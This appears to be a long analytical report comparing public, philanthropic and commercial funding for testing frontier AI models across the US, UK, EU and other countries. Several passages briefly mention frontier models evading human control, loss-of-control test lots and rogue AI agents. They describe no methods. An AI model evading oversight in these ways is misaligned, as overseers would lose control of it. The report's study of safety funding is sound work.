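|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for agency proposals, September 2025 | 15 | 32 times | 13 times | 5 times |
| Publication of the request, April 2026 | 8 | 6 times | 4 times | 2 times |

The three-month and 6.5-month columns reflect METR's January 2026 estimates, the first for the period since 2024 and the second for the whole series since 2019. The choice of doubling time matters more than the exact start date. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. An early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that limit by spring 2026, so the last months of the calculation are extrapolation. The tasks also come mostly from software work, so the trend may not hold for other abilities, such as helping with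 biological weapons.

CAISI would need less than thirteen times the money for tasks thirteen times as long. The cost of human baselines grows roughly in proportion to task length, but secure rooms, contracts with developers and much of the software cost about the same whatever the length. The calculation shows that officials had to choose a sum before anyone could know what the tests would involve, because on every assumption in the table, the longest task a model could handle at least doubled between the request and the end of the stopgap.

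### Faster ways to pay

The lag would matter less if CAISI could get money without waiting for the annual bill. IFP describes several ways to do this, with varying amounts and restrictions.

The largest source is NIST's research account. IFP puts it at about $1.1 billion and estimates that the agency's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of it. That estimate may be too high, because $405 million of the $1,249 million Congress provided for 2026 was for one-off projects chosen by its members. Even 70% of the remaining $844 million is about $590 million, and a $16 million increase for CAISI would take less than 3% of that. NIST also carried $81 million of unspent research money into fiscal 2026, five times the increase, although much of it may already have been promised to other projects.

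The 2026 deal limited such transfers. Agencies needed congressional approval to move money to create or eliminate programmes, or to cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%. Federal Budget IQ adds that agencies had to submit their proposed transfers by July. NIST could perhaps find $16 million through small cuts in many places, but the ceiling on CAISI might still be an obstacle. The ceiling applies to money from the AI allocation, and the committees might object if NIST used other funds to exceed it. Seeking approval takes time, though probably far less than 15 months.

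The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments and could support a quick expansion of CAISI. It suits a secure room better than salaries or test suites, which are recurring costs.

The Economy Act lets federal agencies buy services from one another, so a department planning to use a frontier model could pay CAISI to test it first. CAISI can also borrow staff from other agencies, or bring in people from universities for a limited period. IFP considers these measures too piecemeal to support even a minimal centre, let alone the $84 million one it recommends. Payments from other agencies also give those agencies a say in what CAISI tests. A department that buys a test of its own chatbot has no particular reason to pay for a study of whether frontier models can evade human control.

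The Technology Modernization Fund is the only channel outside the annual spending bill that clearly provided money. It raised CAISI's budget by half for two years. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the lag claim, that the government has no way to pay quickly. However, the loan was small and temporary, which makes it hard to use for building a permanent staff.

The 15-month budget process also does not explain why CAISI's appropriation stayed flat. The process delays increases, but Congress has set CAISI's budget three times since 2024, once through a full-year stopgap that mostly repeated the previous year's figures. In January 2026 it wrote a new instruction for CAISI and again chose $10 million. The later request for $27 million may well have come too late to prepare for Mythos Preview, but the flat budget before that request looks more like a decision, either by officials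 not to ask for more or by legislators not to provide it.

### Testing money at Defense, Energy and the National Science Foundation

Federal bodies besides CAISI also test AI, so CAISI's budget understates what the government spends on testing. What those bodies spend on testing is very hard to separate from spending on larger programmes.

The Defense Department has by far the most money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, about 1,700 times the request for CAISI. The article gives no separate figure for testing. The machines could run evaluations, but they could also train models or process intelligence, so attributing even 1% of the total to testing would be guesswork. The $46 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass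 some spending by simple majority. Defense Daily reports that a senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel has said Congress is out of time to use it.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have the expertise and facilities to test whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats with Energy or Homeland Security, so those departments would pay part of the cost. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would give Energy $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. That total covers everything from nuclear warheads to basic physics, and it doesn't show how much, if any, would go to AI testing.

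For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, $30 million for its pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The pilot gives researchers access to computing power and data. Some of them may use it for safety evaluation, but the $30 million covers the whole pilot. The House Science Committee has voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law. The resource's future budget depends on the foundation's, which for 2027 could be anywhere from the $4.0 billion the administration requested to the $8.8 billion in the Senate appropriations committee's bill. The House appropriations committee's figure is $7 billion.

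Federal spending on AI testing could therefore have grown substantially while CAISI's appropriation stayed the same. Congress could find out only by requiring the departments to report testing as a separate item, as NIST now does for CAISI.

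## What the budgets of Britain, the European Union and other governments show

Britain already publishes a separate budget for its testing institute, UK AISI, and plans it several years ahead. UK AISI therefore avoids two of the problems CAISI faces, which are that its budget is part of a much larger account and that it has to negotiate its funding every year. Britain also funded its institute before any AI disaster had occurred.

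### The first £100 million

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the predecessor of UK AISI. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.) The announcement came 33 days after an open letter that could be counted as the first public alarm. In the letter, published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, asked developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. By comparison, CAISI's requested increase for 2027 will have been pending for at least eight months when the current stopgap law expires.

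The comparison makes Britain look a little better than it should. Ministers had already mentioned plans for a taskforce in March, so the letter can hardly have been the only cause. They also presented the money as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe, and the focus on safety grew over the following months. The money had yet to be spent when it was announced, and the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was not in post until June.

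When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised to fund it each year at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Britain made this long-term commitment in response to public worry and a few striking new models, which is evidence against the view that governments need a disaster before they will pay for more than a token institute.

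### A flat budget to 2030

The Treasury's Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, the institute's parent department, DSIT, published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each year after that through 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The British financial year ends in March, so this money covers tests until March 2030.

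A footnote to the plan describes the funding as enough "to maintain current operations", even though it is a 9% cut. Perhaps the 2025/26 figure included one-off costs. Even a flat budget would buy less each year as prices rise. The table compares the plan with what UK AISI would need to keep its 2025/26 buying power, assuming 2% inflation.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Planned budget in 2026/27 prices | Needed to match 2025/26 |
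|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60m | £60.0m | £67.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £58.8m | £68.7m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £57.7m | £70.0m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £56.5m | £71.4m |
| Total | £240m | £233.0m | £277.5m |

Inflation alone costs UK AISI £7 million over the four years and cuts the real value of its budget in the last year by about 6%. The drop from £66 million accounts for a larger loss. Together they leave the institute £37.5 million short of its 2025/26 buying power over the same period, which is more than half a year's funding. The true loss is probably larger, since UK AISI competes for staff with AI developers, where pay has little to do with general inflation.

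DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation over the period, and the National Measurement System, the British programme closest to NIST's traditional work, rises from £130 million to £145 million. Of the nine lines in DSIT's table, only UK AISI and the contribution to EU programmes are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. UK AISI's flat budget, like CAISI's $10 million, therefore looks like a decision about the institute rather than part of a general cut to research.

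### What a multi-year settlement is worth

A manager at UK AISI who wants to build a new cyber range can plan for the staff who will maintain it in 2028, while a manager at CAISI has only a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The difference matters most for the parts of evaluation infrastructure that take years to become useful, such as secure rooms and specialist teams. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), by CaSE, a British group that campaigns for research funding, notes that DSIT's plan was the first multi-year budget since 2022 and welcomes the security it gives.

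That security is limited, because the settlement is best understood as a promise that the government could break, though doing so would be embarrassing. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between years and away from work that isn't delivering. UK AISI is a directorate of the department and has no separate legal status to protect its share. Parliament also votes on departments' spending every year, although a government with a majority seldom loses such a vote.

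In its 2025 settlement, the UK government set day-to-day budgets only until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30. The Treasury counts research spending as capital, which is presumably why UK AISI's plan includes the extra year.

The drawback is that somebody has to guess the right sum very early. NIST has to guess up to two years ahead. In June 2025 the Treasury fixed UK AISI's budget for work as late as March 2030, almost five years ahead. Mythos Preview was announced ten months later. If the settlement had been a binding limit, it would have suited a fast-moving technology less well than the American system does.

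But the government reopened the settlement after 16 months. On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI for testing, research and technical standards. That is half the four-year settlement, and many times what inflation would have taken from it. In practice the settlement has served as a guaranteed minimum, which lets an institute ask for more when circumstances change and keep running if the government refuses. CAISI has to defend its existing budget and argue for a larger one in the same bill.

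The announcement doesn't specify the period the £120 million covers, so the annual increase is unclear. If it covers the three years from April 2027, UK AISI's budget rises to £100 million a year. If it covers only the next two, the budget doubles to £120 million a year and then falls back to £60 million, which would help much less with permanent staff. The same announcement includes £23 million over three years from HM Treasury for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth. That may hint that UK AISI's money also covers three years, but the text doesn't confirm it.

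Nor does most of the wider package pay for evaluation. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), by a trade association that had itself asked for more UK AISI funding, counts more than £415 million for AI security. UK AISI gets 29% of that. The rest consists of:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
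- £60 million for AI-based cyber defence

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. These bodies may well make Britain safer, but most of their money is for defending against AI misuse or responding to it. Counting all "AI security" spending as testing would overstate the increase in testing by a factor of more than three.

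AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the new funding in the context of a year of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Determining whether those incidents caused the increase requires comparing Britain with other governments that saw the same events.

### How the European Union buys evaluations

The European Union plans even further ahead than Britain. Its member states agree spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. The EU raises these ceilings by a fixed 2% a year, so the overall budget would keep its value at the inflation rate assumed for UK AISI. The increase was too small in 2022 and 2023, when prices rose much faster. It also applies only to the ceilings, so a contract signed for a fixed sum still loses value.

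Negotiators settled the current ceilings in December 2020, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have set aside money for testing models like it. The European Commission has paid for this work from existing programmes, mainly the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds supercomputers, cybersecurity and digital skills. Flexibility within a large programme partly makes up for rigid totals, and discretion within NIST's research account could do the same for CAISI.

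Unlike Britain, the EU buys much of its testing capacity from outside. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids in 2025 for technical help with safety evaluation, worth up to €9.08 million. It divided the work into six lots. Five covered kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
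- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The sixth lot was for software to run evaluations of AI agents. The lots averaged about €1.5 million each. If the contracts run for three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year, roughly a twentieth of UK AISI's budget. The tender is only part of what the EU spends, because the Commission also pays the AI Office's own technical staff from other funds.

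The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, before the Commission had chosen the contractors who would help it judge the riskiest models. The tender stayed open for bids until later that month. The consequences were limited, because the Act did not let the Commission enforce those duties until August 2026. Whether the contractors were ready by then depends on when the Commission awarded each of the six lots, so the award notices are better evidence of the EU's funding lag than the call for bids.

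The European Commission opened the call for the EU's testing and experimentation facilities in February 2022, closed it in May and had projects running by January 2023, about eleven months after the call opened. CAISI's increase has taken 15 months so far. However, the EU figure leaves out the time the Commission needed to plan the call and get money into the annual programme, so a fair comparison would start earlier and give a longer lag for the EU.

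These facilities let companies try out AI products in realistic settings in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and cities. They have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years, with the EU and the participating countries each paying about half. That averages about €44 million a year, which looks comparable to UK AISI's budget but pays for a different kind of testing. Checking whether a robot can pick fruit without hurting anyone is useful, but it won't show whether a frontier model can take over a network. Counting the €220 million as spending on frontier-model testing would make the EU look like one of the largest funders, when its dedicated tender was worth about 4% as much.

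The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, depend on voluntary agreements. The same spending on testing could achieve more where developers cannot refuse access, although access is of little use to an evaluator with no suitable tests to run.

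### Six smaller programmes

Of the other governments with testing institutes, those that publish a figure spend much less. The table gives the sums announced when each body or programme was founded, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and later budgets may have changed them. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Body | Budget | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024–25 | Government research and testing, and grants to outside researchers |
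| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | — | — | Evaluation guidance and coordination, inside an existing IT agency |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | — | — | Research and testing, inside a state electronics research institute |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based at the Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | The centre's research on trustworthy technology, of which AI testing is one part |
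| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | ₹204.6m for the wider "Safe and Trusted AI" programme | Five years from 2024 | Research projects and tools, including work on bias and privacy |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | — | Setting up the institute, testing, and advice to government |

The easiest comparison is with Canada, which spends C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million). That is about 70% of what Congress allows for CAISI, from an economy less than a tenth the size of the US economy. Canada's spending, like Britain's, counts against the prediction that the largest economy pays the most for a shared good. India's programme costs around US$500,000 a year, enough for little more than a small team.

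Singapore's government announced the S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, and gave the centre the role of AI safety institute in 2024. Counting the whole sum as spending on AI safety would include two years before the institute existed and a good deal of work on other subjects. India's figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its safety programme also covers fairness and privacy.

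Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside larger organisations that already had buildings, administrators and research staff. This is a quick and cheap way to start, but it makes the cost of testing very hard to separate from the cost of the host's other work. The lack of a headline budget figure is therefore weak evidence of low spending. If each institute borrowed 20 people from its host, their salaries would appear only in the host's payroll.

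All of these countries except India belong to the international network of institutes, whose members could save money by sharing tests. Small budgets make sharing more attractive. A government with a few million dollars a year can adapt UK AISI's free software and add tests in its own languages, but building its own cyber ranges might use up its whole budget.

### Almost six times, or eight times?

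Two published comparisons of British and American spending disagree. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts it at about eight times. Neither gives the British figure it used, but only a few figures are plausible.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million and £66 million is about $88.6 million. The table divides possible British budgets by possible American ones. The American figures are CAISI's appropriation, its base in NIST's 2027 submission, the appropriation plus half of the two-year loan, and the unapproved request for 2027.

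| UK AISI budget | CAISI at $10m | CAISI at $11m | CAISI at $15m | CAISI at $27m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60m, the plan from 2026/27 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| £66m, the 2025/26 budget | 8.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| £100m, if the new money covers three years | 13.4 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Transformer's figure matches the ratio of £66 million to $15 million, which is 5.9. Transformer certainly used the American amount, because its article says that CAISI has about $15 million including the loan. It probably used the British amount, because AISI's website still gave its budget as £66 million a year in June 2026, two months after the planned budget had fallen to £60 million. The Associated Press says that CAISI receives $10 million, which makes the ratio 8.1 if AISI's budget is £60 million.

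The loan explains most of the gap. Leaving it out raises the ratio by half, from 5.9 to 8.9, and using the later British budget lowers it to 8.1. Exchange rates have a much smaller effect. At $1.25 to the pound, the two ratios would still differ, at 5.5 and 7.5. Currency movements alone could account for the difference only if the pound had gained more than a third against the dollar between the two articles.

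Each outlet's American figure was reasonable for its date. Transformer wrote in the summer of 2026, when CAISI still had the second half of its loan. The Associated Press wrote in the autumn, after the two fiscal years that the loan covered had ended. Eight times is the better description of early December 2026, provided that none of the £120 million has reached UK AISI yet. The ratio could soon fall to three if Congress grants the $27 million and Britain keeps to its old plan, or rise above thirteen if Britain's new money starts in April 2027 and CAISI stays at $10 million.

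None of these ratios compares spending on tests alone. UK AISI has committed more than £15 million to grants, some through the Alignment Project, its fund for outside research into making AI systems behave as intended. CAISI also works on standards. Nobody can say how much more Britain spends on testing a frontier model until the institutes publish their spending by activity.

### Spending that the budgets miss

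DSIT warns that its planned figures will not necessarily match what it spends each year. Because UK AISI is a directorate, its actual spending is part of the department's total in DSIT's annual report and accounts. NIST left a quarter of its AI money for later in fiscal 2025, and UK AISI could easily do the same because it competes with AI developers for staff. If it struggled to fill its posts, an extra £120 million would achieve less than the headline figure suggests.

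Budgets also leave out help in kind. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which Britain pays for from other budgets. CAISI would have to buy comparable computing power or borrow it from another agency, so the real gap between CAISI and UK AISI may be wider than eight to one. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will also give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government puts in £100 million. The developers set the prices of their own models, so the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. A public laboratory that relies on the credits would also have a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

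Spending on secret work is even harder to count. UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and UK AISI's interim director used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. Britain publishes one combined budget for its intelligence agencies, so spending on any model testing inside GCHQ would not appear separately. American intelligence agencies may also test models. If they do a lot of it, the United States could spend more than Britain on testing overall while giving far less to its public institute.

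Budgets also don't measure how good the tests are. UK AISI's budget would be the same even if every frontier model had already beaten all its cyber ranges. A better comparison would count the serious weaknesses each institute found in the same model under the same conditions. That would require CAISI to resume publishing its results.

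## How much philanthropies, AI developers and audit clients spend on evaluation

Philanthropies committed about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, more than five times the combined budgets of UK AISI and CAISI. That figure is the sum of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. The total includes alignment research, training courses, policy work and much else besides testing. None of the big funders' totals shows how much went to evaluation.

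### Adding up the grants

The bulletin's figures come from grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, or are guesses where there was no better source. The last row of the table is a simple sum, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Public grant lists; a staff member's post |
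| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from grants it was still finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A staff member's post; a target it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit of its plans for all causes in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
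| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Estimate; private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Programme announcement; estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly running totals |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. It mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview advises wealthy donors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has funded SFF since 2019, and Moskovitz began funding it this year.

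Even Coefficient's total for 2025 varies by source. The $409 million combines two public lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The list for its AI fund alone comes to $324 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024. These differences are tolerable, but the public lists are a poor guide to 2026. In the November bulletin they came to $287 million for that year so far, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone.

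Longview's total is even less certain. The running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in half a year, and the July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled that increase to estimate $354 million for the full year. By November the bulletin's compiler had switched to $200 million, a figure from an old recruitment page.

Counts like these often include money that has been promised but not yet paid. Coefficient announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, about one year's share. Counting all $68 million in 2026 would overstate that year's funding by $45 million. SFF publishes recommendations, which can change. The total for its 2026 main round fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks, and SFF publicly withdrew one grant it had announced.

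Adding what recipients report to what funders report causes double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research group, received in 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025, so adding the two sources would count nearly all of the $30 million twice. Funders also pass money to one another. Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some of those donors may report the same money themselves. Manifund thinks the overlaps in its own table are too small to matter much.

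In principle, a database of individual grants could separate evaluation spending from other spending. Manifund runs one called Trace, which covers $3.5 billion of grants since 2007. But software assigns most of its subject labels, and Manifund fills in estimated totals for funders that don't publish their grants. Individual grants account for only 9% of the money recorded for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

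### How much pays for tests

Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion this year. Spending about 8% of that on testing would match UK AISI's planned £60 million budget, and spending 1% would match CAISI's appropriation. Neither share seems implausible, but Coefficient's largest named grant is for other work. It gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. The grant is about twice UK AISI's annual budget, so private funders can also compete with public institutes for staff. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under human control and investigates incidents, will get more than $70 million over two years. Part of Epoch AI's money pays for benchmarks, though many of them measure general ability rather than danger.

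Calls for proposals give a better idea of the size and length of evaluation grants. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, invited proposals for improving tests of AI capabilities. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years, and set a higher bar for companies than for non-profits. A grant at the upper end would pay for a small team, or for a few cyber ranges if the engineers were available.

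AI developers have paid for much less of this shared work. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million and says the grantees were chosen from over 100 proposals. The funded projects included tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and a benchmark for attacks on industrial control systems. The fund announced its last grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. Its size, over about three years and with some of the money coming from philanthropies, fits the prediction that developers would free-ride on shared tests.

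SFF recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the recipients based on their websites and put 86% of the money under AI. This method is reasonable for separating AI from biosecurity, but it can't separate a group's spending on model tests from its spending on policy papers.

Hardware for checking compliance with an international AI agreement has received very little funding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that intercept data passing between chips, power sensors and tamper-proof server cases. Inspectors could use these to confirm that a data centre ran only what its owner declared, or that a developer ran a required safety test on the model it released. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the unsolved problems and expect that people will be able to get round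 the hardware until the research advances. Documented grants for such hardware appear to have totalled about $4.1 million in 2024, a fortieth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. SFF has since offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million, partly funded by Tallinn, for developers that start inspecting one another's security before releasing models.

Investors also fund AI safety companies. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, by New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, counts 25 investment rounds worth about $626 million in 2025, up from 20 rounds worth $369 million in 2024. It defines safety very broadly. Two of the largest recent rounds, at $150 million each, went to LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Companies also spend investors' money on products and sales staff, so these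 totals are a weak guide to spending on tests.

### From application to payment

Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about it. That is as much as Congress allows CAISI in a year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Coefficient mostly looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications, which saves time but probably favours people its staff already know.

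SFF decides more slowly and more collectively. In its 2026 main round, which had three tracks, twelve part-time recommenders assessed applications and the two donors funded the resulting list. About 40 other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for urgent grants outside the round. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that this year's round had caused confusion and delays. Schmidt Sciences invites academics to apply to themed calls but otherwise accepts no unsolicited proposals. Longview finds most projects through its own research.

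| Source of money | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, grants of up to $20,000 | Application to decision | 5 days on average |
| Coefficient, its own example of a fast grant | First conversation to approval | 12 days |
| Coefficient, call for training and community projects | Application to decision | Up to 3 months |
| SFF, 2026 main round | Closing date to published recommendations | 161 days |
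| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI call | Closing date to 1 November 2026, with no award announced | 168 days so far |
| CAISI's requested increase for 2027 | Usual deadline for agency proposals to the end of the stopgap law | 15 months so far |

The periods aren't strictly comparable because they start and stop at different stages, and Schmidt Sciences may have told its winners privately. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which promotes quicker grants, criticizes big funders for taking months. The project's own first round divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants, so most received nothing despite the quick decisions. Payment can follow approval closely, as when Epoch AI recorded its $22.7 million in October, a month after Coefficient announced the renewal.

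Private money therefore avoids most of the delay in the federal budget, at least for organisations that funders know and trust, but hiring still takes time. Coefficient says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that there are more promising projects than people to do them. It is spending now partly because organisations need time to recruit and plan, which makes money today more valuable to it than the same money in two years.

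Public grants for outside researchers are similar in size to many private ones. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million UK AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. A programme run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with CAISI, offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year of research on making AI reliable and controllable. Private funders give more in total and make a few very large grants, which let an organisation hire permanent staff.

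### How evaluators pay their bills

METR is funded mainly by donations, including money from Schmidt Sciences, UK AISI and funds run by Longview, as well as grants recommended by SFF. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described an earlier, looser policy that allowed such donations from staff other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding.

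METR still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which an evaluator cannot buy without the developer's consent. METR says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, have given it access to models and free tokens. The tokens for one test may not be worth much. UK AISI's ten runs on its first cyber range used up to a billion tokens in total, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million, or about three weeks' pay for one of the offensive cyber specialists NIST wants to hire. Larger token limits and repeated tests of many models would cost far more, but an evaluator with enough donations could still buy the tokens.

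Apollo Research usually charges developers the market rate for evaluations, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and work that would misrepresent its results. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the client. These rules address some of the ways a client could buy a favourable report, but they can't stop a client from choosing a more lenient evaluator.

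In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y are paying for a product that monitors AI coding agents, while philanthropy continues to support Apollo's governance work and some research. Apollo didn't disclose how much it raised. It reserved two seats on its planned six-member board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Some of its customers could be companies whose models it also tests, so its independence will depend partly on how separate the product business is from its testing.

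Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, is also commercial. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. This isn't directly comparable to CAISI's $10 million a year, because the investors bought a share of a business that also sells security tools, and they expect a return.

Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a non-profit that tests OpenAI's models with the foundation's money would have an indirect tie to the company. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published the list of grants it was finalising in June. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that by default it will donate the shares it receives from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial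 interest in companies its policy work could affect.

### The Alignment Project

A pooled fund lets companies pay for research without each one choosing its own researcher. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, the largest such fund led by a government institute. In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 projects and a total fund of £27 million. If all the money went to those projects, each would receive £450,000 on average, but some of it may be for later rounds.

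The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. They have not published how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot tell what share comes from developers, or how much is cash rather than computing power. A sum of spending could also count Schmidt Sciences' contribution three times, in its own total, in the Alignment Project's and in the amount UK AISI distributes.

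The fund resembles the central pool that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors, except that contributions are voluntary and the money supports alignment research rather than tests of the donors' next models. A developer can therefore stop paying when it dislikes the findings. Some of the research may lead to better tests, but counting the £27 million as evaluation spending would overstate how much is spent on tests. A similar pool could pay for them.

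### Audits as a source of demand

Developers now promise to use outside evaluators more often, which should increase demand for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the commitment to use outside auditors is voluntary and doesn't specify who pays. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

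Anthropic goes further in its own pledge to let embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, follow how it trains and releases models. The first evaluator it named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while non-profits would use their own funds in the pilots under discussion. Donors to those non-profits would then be paying for work that the accord allows developers to fund.

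METR became the first non-profit to work inside Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic office space, hardware and access close to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

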